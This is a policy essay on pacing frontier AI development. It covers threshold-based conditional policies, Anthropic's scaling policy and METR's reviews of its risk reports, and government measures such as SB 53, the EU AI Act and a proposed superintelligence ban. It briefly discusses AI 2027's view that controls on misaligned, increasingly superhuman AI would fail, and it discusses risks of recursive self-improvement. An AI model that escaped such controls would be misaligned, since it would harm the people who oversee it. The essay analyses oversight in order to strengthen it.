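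Even the group's members have disagreed about when the government should start pacing AI development. In August, they were all confident that it should pace development aggressively once AI can fully automate coding. Some thought it should start immediately, while others expected an immediate start to do little or no good. By November, they were all calling for a pause or substantial pacing. In terms of the invented table, their estimate of the fast world's probability had crossed the break-even point.

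### Would the measures both camps accept be enough?

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another author of AI 2027. The statement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists policies they all support. They agree that developers of the most advanced models should disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should test the models during and after training. They want governments to protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology, and they oppose letting today's AI run critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for it.

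The Institute for Progress similarly limited its 23 proposals to measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Such measures address most of O'Shaughnessy's worries about diverted resources, heavy burdens and excluded groups.

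Measures such as disclosure and audits have serious gaps if AI advances quickly. Disclosure can show a government that AI research is accelerating, but it doesn't slow the research down. The two camps also disagree about whether people could control very advanced AI whose aims differ from human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring and limits on what AI systems may do will help manage the effects. AI 2027 accepts this for weaker systems, but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If AI 2027 is right, better audits would document the danger, but nobody could contain it.

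The agreement also rested on a forecast. Everyone who signed it thought at the time that AI able to do virtually everything as well as top humans would probably not arrive before 2029, which seemed to leave time for ordinary policymaking. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor don't share that forecast, but they agreed in the statement that their view of AI as a normal technology would have failed if such AI came within the decade.

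Ordinary policymaking has also been slow. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan could point to no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers, although both camps wanted all three. They blame a political system with too many veto points. Resilience requires action by Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals and utilities, while the president can order a restriction alone. Their programme is therefore poorly suited to a world in which the critical period is a year or two away, unless governments act much faster than they have so far.

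The shared measures are still useful in the fast world because stricter policies depend on some of them. Auditors who can see how a company uses its computing power could also enforce a pause. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could impose a pause today with almost no preparation, but that preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Whether preparing leads to a loss of 60, 35 or 90 in the fast world therefore depends mainly on whether the government would act on what the auditors found.

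## Tying decisions to evidence that can be measured

A conditional policy is a measure agreed in advance that takes effect when specified evidence appears. For example, a government can decide in advance how it will respond to an auditor's finding. This approach suits people who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, because a sceptic who expects the evidence never to appear gives up little by agreeing to act on it. The two sides still have to agree on what would count as evidence and how early to respond.

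Suppose a legislature wants outside audits of AI companies to be compulsory by the time AI can complete projects that take a person a working year. It has to do five things:

1. Choose an indicator that rises before the danger arrives. The time horizon is one candidate.
2. Set a threshold that two people looking at the same results would apply in the same way.
3. Name who measures the indicator and how often, preferably someone whom the companies neither pay nor choose.
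4. Fix the response, including which companies it covers and when it lapses if the indicator stops rising.
5. Leave enough lead time for the response to work before AI reaches the level of concern.

### An eighth of the level of concern

Take 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, as the level of concern. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a law takes twelve months to pass, the horizon doubles three times while the legislature works, which multiplies it by eight. The legislature therefore has to start at 2,000 ÷ 8 = 250 hours. If it starts at 1,000 hours, which sounds like halfway, AI reaches the level of concern eight months before the law takes effect, and has a horizon of 8,000 hours by the time it does. In general:

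Trigger = level of concern ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Lead time includes testing as well as debates and votes. If evaluators need four months to run and publish their tests, the twelve months become sixteen. The legislature could shorten the lead time by passing the law now and leaving it dormant, so that an agency needs only two months to bring it into force. The table gives the trigger in each case.

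| Lead time | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months (slow tests, then a new law) | 50 hours | 125 hours | 410 hours |
| 12 months (a new law) | 125 hours | 250 hours | 610 hours |
| 2 months (a dormant law) | 1,260 hours | 1,410 hours | 1,640 hours |

Setting the trigger still requires a forecast of how fast the capability will grow, and forecasters disagree about that rate. With a lead time of sixteen months, their disagreement changes the trigger eightfold, but passing the law early and leaving it dormant reduces the change to about 30%. The policy then depends less on forecasts, and the government can wait for better evidence before imposing any burden.

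An early trigger can also be wasteful. If the horizon's growth slows to one doubling every seven months after it passes 250 hours, a law that takes twelve months to come into force will apply nine months before AI reaches the level of concern, and companies will pay for audits before they are needed.

Measurement may cause more trouble than the growth rate. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the model could have been five months behind the estimate or ten months ahead of it. METR's tests are also unreliable above 16 hours, so nobody can yet tell whether a model has reached 250 hours. For that trigger to work, someone would have to write much longer tasks and pay people to spend weeks on them.

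### Anthropic's factor of two

Anthropic has set itself a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version sets two conditions that must both hold for the threshold to be met. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI doing research rather than to more computing power or other inputs. By then, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

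METR had already criticized how Anthropic measured this risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Most tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In May, METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the finding. It identified weaknesses in the survey and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

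METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no public reports of the model automating a whole field. The company's conclusion was sound, but its method might have given the same answer for a more dangerous model. METR asked for indicators that would give earlier warning.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026), a consultant's account of the episode, compares this with the private version of the report that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied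 a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL reports. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In the same week as the review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

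Careful readers could disagree about whether the threshold was crossed because it is vague. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest pace the company had sustained, while METR's doubling is relative to the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. The policy covers overall progress, while METR measured well-specified tasks. The policy also doesn't specify how likely a crossing must be before it applies. METR's main published estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is read as a probability distribution, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. A rule that applies when a crossing is more likely than not would not have required a response, but a rule that applies unless the company is 90% sure it is below the threshold would have.

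### Late, private and easy to change

METR's review of the July models also came late, almost four months after the date it covered. By then, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, one in August or September and another in September or October. In the audit law example, four months is long enough for a full doubling.

The pace of overall progress is a late indicator. Cotra reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, and that better methods depend on computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, overall progress doubles only after methods improve two to three times as fast, which takes a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour. An indicator based on labour would therefore rise long before progress reached Anthropic's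 threshold. But the available evidence on labour is mostly employees' impressions, so a government that wants earlier warning has to accept a less reliable indicator.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is one attempt at a better measure. It grades research work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share at AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction with human oversight, rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That is at least one doubling every five or six weeks, so an annual report would have missed nearly the whole rise. The index is a flawed trigger for restrictions because companies have no standard method for it and AI helps grade AI's work. A company that would face restrictions at 50% would also have a reason to grade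 borderline tasks as AL3 rather than AL4.

Anthropic controls the definitions of its thresholds as well as the data. In the August report, the company changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that can "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that its models may give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. A more detailed definition can be an improvement, but a company invites suspicion when it rewrites a threshold that its models are approaching. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi expects AI companies to adjust the thresholds they cross.

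The promised response is just as easy to change. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can alter it at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has defended that flexibility as necessary. It may be, since a company can't foresee every circumstance, but outsiders can't rely on a response that the company may revise when it is due.

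In fairness to Anthropic, outsiders can make most of these criticisms only because it gave METR access, and a rival that published nothing would have looked safer. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote in November that Anthropic had begun the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. He has also promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

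### What governments have acted on

Governments have begun to act too, though few of their measures work like a conditional policy.

| Measure | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Calls for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Neither a forecast nor a threshold; it lets officials take measurements |
| US export-control action, June 2026 | Made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for 19 days | Neither, as far as the public can tell |
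| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Would ban superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development | A forecast for the pause, capabilities for the list of traits |
| California's SB 53 | Makes developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Measured computing power and revenue |
| EU AI Act | Makes developers assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Mainly measured computing power |
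| Chinese statements, November 2026 | Promise faster legislation and safety standards | Neither so far, though one essay cites a forecast |

The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. Officials may be applying a careful threshold in private, but companies can't prepare for it and the public can't check whether officials treat everyone alike.

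Access before release would also come too late to warn of an intelligence explosion. Unreleased models speed up Anthropic's research the most, and a company could use such a model for months without starting the 30-day period.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The pause it proposes would begin without any new measurement, so the case for it depends on a forecast that the danger is close enough to justify stopping now. The bill's list of precursor traits looks more like a conditional policy, but a trait must be well defined to work as a trigger. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would already cover existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority. Enforcing that ban would require a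 test for when AI-assisted research becomes self-improvement. METR saw much of Anthropic's internal data and still found it hard to settle even how much AI speeds up research there.

The laws in California and the EU rely on the computing power used to train a model rather than on forecasts. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate other models. The number of operations is a fairly objective measure, and developers can count them before training ends.

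A threshold based on computing operations can stop tracking capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. California's law does not treat those models as frontier models if it counts operations in the same way. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of them, but any fixed threshold will become a worse measure of capability as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, then after two years a developer needs a ninth of the computing power to reach the same capability.

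Unlike a release-based rule, SB 53 does address models used internally, by requiring large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use to the state. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. A transparency law can require a company to describe its precautions without requiring it to take any particular ones.

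China's planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). That month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is a sign of official concern, but it contains no indicator and commits nobody to a response.

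### Six weeks, or two to three days

Like governments' laws, companies' own measures can be tested. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would merely change who leads. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a small step alone, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.

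AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5–7% of the six weeks. If the effects added up, Anthropic would need about twelve such delays to gain a month.

The estimate comes from a group whose forecast dates have moved by years, but a policy's effect can be easier to estimate than a date. A modeller runs the same model with and without the delay, so an error in the starting level of capability shifts both results in the same direction and much of it cancels. An error about how much the next large training run contributes to research would not cancel. Even if the true effect is ten times larger than the estimate, the delay gains a month at most. A supporter can reply that postponement isn't the main purpose, and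 that six weeks of work on security may be worth far more than a three-day postponement. To judge that, outsiders would need to know which tests the new security has to pass before training starts, and whether it will pass them before January.

The announcement also includes a rule that becomes stricter as progress speeds up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. With one new model a year, the wait would take up 4% of the time between models. With one every six weeks, which is close to Anthropic's recent pace, it takes up a third. Nobody has to forecast the speed of progress or decide whether the company has crossed a line. The rule limits research less than these figures suggest, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

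### The information that would change a decision

Better evidence is worth paying for when it could change what a government does. In the invented example with a slow and a fast world, an official who gives the fast world a 30% chance would prepare. The official would also prepare at 20% or 40%, so a study that might move the estimate to either figure would make no difference. A study that might move it to 8% or 60% could change the decision, because the official would wait at 8% and restrict at 60%.

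Evidence from inside the companies is the most likely to have that effect, because so much of it already exists. In September Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in the leading laboratories, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he supported giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, KSL reports. The terms matter as much as the access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future, but a government can't base a law on one company's restraint.

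Regular reports on internal models would help even without an evaluator on site. A company could report the day most of its staff gained access to a model, how much computing power went into the model and what share of research the model leads. Anthropic argues that other developers could publish measurements like its own. They would have to do so often. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and by October its leaders had issued an early update because an annual report could not keep up, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. In those months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5% to about 25%.

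Tests of open-ended work would address the largest gap in the existing indicators. Lee observes that at work people often don't know what needs doing, change their goals along the way and disagree about whether the result is any good. An evaluator could repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with each new model, mix its papers with human ones, ask independent reviewers to grade them without knowing which is which, and compare the acceptance rates. If the AI rate rose from zero to near the human level, that would be a better sign that an automated researcher is approaching than another record on a coding test.

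Cost is the weakest objection to this approach. METR's exercise took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about eleven full-time people, plus the companies' own staff. Finding eleven people who understand the work and don't want a job at one of the companies would be harder than paying them. The burden could still be heavy for small developers, which is a reason to follow California and reserve the most demanding duties for companies with large revenues.

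A more serious objection is that publishing the details could help rivals go faster. But the public can learn whether a company has crossed its threshold, how confident the evaluators are and which conclusion the withheld evidence supports without seeing those details. For the details themselves, Zvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A government that holds such secrets has to protect them from spies, and might be tempted to use them to speed up its own programme.

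Evidence supports the objection about regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the rules meant to restrain them. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) observed that AI companies had written most of the existing risk thresholds, and called for governments, academics and civil society to help set and oversee them. In 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a company's systems. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but pointed to decisions that went against its commercial interests. He says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed, and that it held back its most capable models from general release between February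 and June.

Companies will keep some influence over any threshold because they know the most about their systems. A legislature can limit that influence by letting companies advise on what to measure while someone else sets the threshold, appoints the evaluators and decides what to publish. It can also require public notice and a stated reason before anyone changes a threshold, and keep the old threshold in force for models that have already come close to it.
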